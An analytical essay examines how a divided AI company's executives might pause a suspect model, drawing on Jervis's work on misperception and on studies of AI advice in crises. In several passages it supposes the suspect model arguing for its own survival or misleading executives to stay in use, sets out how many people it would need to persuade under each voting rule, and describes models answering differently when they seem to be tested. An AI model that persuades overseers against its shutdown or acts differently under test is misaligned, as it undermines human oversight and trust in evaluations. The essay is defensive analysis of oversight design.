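Suppose the five executives agree to stop using the model for 3 weeks, and each runs a team that uses it. If each quietly moves halfway from the agreement toward their own preference, the teams will stay off the model for 1.5, 2, 3, 4.5 and 7.5 weeks. The average is 3.7 weeks, longer than agreed, but the model is off everywhere for only 1.5 weeks, and one running copy of a misaligned model may be enough to cause harm.

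Uneven results don't prove that anyone bargained, because orders from a single leader can go wrong too. In July 2026 OpenAI missed one version of the model it was shutting down, apparently by accident. Gaps caused by routine should appear where the task is unfamiliar or the instructions are unclear, while gaps caused by bargaining should appear in the teams whose leaders wanted something else. Either problem is smaller when one group controls all the computers running the model and can switch it off without the other teams' help.

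### How a rival can misread a compromise

A rival company sees the announcement of a 3-week pause but not the five preferences behind it. If it assumes that one person chose the pause, it will ask what 3 weeks was meant to achieve. That may be too short to retrain a large model and too long for a small repair, so the rival might decide that the pause is an invitation to slow down together. It slows down too, then feels betrayed when the first company restarts in week four, as that company's executives had agreed to do.

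Jervis predicted this kind of mistake in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), a list of fourteen ways states misjudge one another. One is seeing other states as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Officials see another government's finished policy and construct a rational explanation for it, even though they know the same method couldn't explain their own policies.

Jervis gives the example of a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s. Officials in Washington and Berlin were trying to settle it, but their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. If a team under one of the five executives keeps using the suspect model, a rival that notices may similarly conclude that the whole pause is a trick.

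People can also mistake part of a government for all of it. In 1918 Allied governments wrongly thought that Japan was preparing to intervene in Siberia without American consent. This was partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, who was in the minority that wanted to intervene without it. A company that hears about its rival mainly from the rival's safety researchers could easily overestimate how long the rival will pause.

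An example makes the size of the mistake clearer. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the company wants to slow the race. If one person runs the company, they might announce a short pause 80% of the time when they want to slow the race and 10% of the time when they don't. The announcement should then raise the rival's estimate to about 77%. A divided committee might announce a short pause 60% of the time when it leans toward slowing down and 40% of the time when it doesn't, so the estimate should rise only to about 39%.

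In a later article, *War and Misperception*, Jervis argues that when the other side does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives, and seldom that they misread its situation. After the restart, the rival is therefore more likely to decide that the company was dishonest than that it was divided, and may not trust the next pause.

A rival can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real signal as internal politics. Anthropic's delay looks at least partly like a deliberate signal, because Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also proposes principles for AI legislation. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community and that its shares jumped on the news. A suspicious rival could see the delay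 as an attempt to please investors or critics.

A company that wants others to understand a pause should say what would end it and what response it hopes for. A rival can then check whether several of the company's executives explain the pause the same way. If they don't, the pause is more likely to be a compromise.

### When the suspect model gives advice

Unlike Kennedy's advisers, who were debating missiles, an AI company's executives may get help with their decision from the system under suspicion. They may ask it to summarize the evidence, estimate the cost of a pause or draft the memo. Anthropic acknowledges part of this danger in its policy, which notes that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. Assessors should therefore consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect.

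The voting rule affects how much harm a dishonest adviser can do. Suppose the model wants to stay in use and can persuade an executive to prefer no pause. The number of people it has to win over is different under each rule:

| Rule | People the model must persuade |
|---|---|
| **Stopping needs everyone's consent** | None, because the head of product already refuses |
| **One person who favors a pause decides** | 1 |
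| **Simple majority** | 2 |
| **Restarting needs everyone's consent, and the model is already off** | 4 |

If the model can persuade only the chief scientist, majority rule still produces a one-week pause. Majority rule offers much less protection if all five executives read the same summary, because one misleading paragraph could influence everyone. The executives should get some of their evidence from people or older systems that don't rely on the suspect model.

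The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made an early attempt to study AI advice in a crisis. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts discussed an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organizers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences.

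The assistant seemed more likely to slow the group down than to speed it up. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and the reasons for its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The organizers also had them consider a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials doubted the video, public anger could push them to act before they had checked it.

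Chivvis and Kavanagh thought an AI adviser could reduce groupthink by raising neglected options, or worsen it if people trusted the system too much. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger in the meeting. They also expected the agency that built the system to gain influence, because its assumptions would shape the advice. The Defense Department has more money for AI than the State Department, so military views might have more influence. At an AI company, the research group that runs the internal assistant could gain a similar advantage over the safety team.

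The workshop also considered an adversary that let an AI system make its decisions. The experts found its intentions very hard to judge because they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each move. Chivvis and Kavanagh worried that officials would assume an aggressive move was part of the system's design when it might be a malfunction. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the adversary's weapon used AI than when only a human operator was involved.

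The Carnegie exercise can help identify possibilities, but it can't show how often they would occur. It was one workshop about one crisis, with no comparison group working without the assistant. The assistant was hypothetical, and nobody suspected it of having aims of its own.

Other researchers have tested real models, mostly by having them make the decisions themselves. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which five models chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict, in simulated 14-day crises. All five were prone to sudden escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines newer models in simulated nuclear crises. It also summarizes another study that compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and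 the way researchers framed the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

*AI Arms and Influence* also describes a tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. These were older models, and newer ones may behave differently. But if such differences persist, choosing one company's model over another could affect the advice as much as choosing one human adviser over another does.

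Rehearsals may not reveal what a model will advise in a real crisis. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states the problem in its title. If a model answers one way when it seems to be under test and another way when it doesn't, a company could rehearse a shutdown with its AI adviser many times and still be surprised by the advice it gets in a real one.

None of these studies has a model advise a divided group about whether to switch that same model off. Researchers could test this with volunteers by secretly instructing the adviser to argue for its own survival in half of the groups, then checking whether majority rule or unanimous consent gave better protection.

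### When arguing leads to a better decision

The best case for bargaining is that people who disagree can catch one another's mistakes. Suppose five executives must decide whether a model is dangerous, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right. A majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If all five instead repeat one AI summary that is right 70% of the time, the majority will be no more accurate than a single executive. And if each has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because the model is deceiving them separately, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on one of them.

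People from different professions are especially useful because what is routine for one can be new to another. Bendor and Hammond mention the US Army Corps of Engineers, where newly hired environmental analysts asked questions about water projects that were standard in their own field but strange to the engineers. A security engineer who sees a clean test result may never wonder whether the model knew it was being tested, but a safety researcher would ask at once.

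Bendor and Hammond also point out that open bargaining can warn a leader that subordinates know something the leader doesn't. Subordinates who know more than the leader have the most influence when the leader is unaware that they do. If the head of product suddenly offers concessions to avoid a particular test, the chief executive should ask what the test might find.

How long the executives should argue also depends on whether the model keeps running in the meantime. Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, and discussion raises the chance of a right one from 70% to 84%. The discussion then prevents 14 units of expected harm. If the model keeps running and each day adds 2 units of expected harm, the executives should argue for no more than a week. If they switch the model off first, and each day without it does half a unit of harm, they can argue for up to four weeks.

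Bargaining is most likely to improve a decision when the executives broadly want the same thing, have separate sources of evidence and can stop the model while they talk. It will probably make the decision worse when they want different things and the model keeps running until they agree, because anyone who wants to keep it running can get their way by prolonging the argument.
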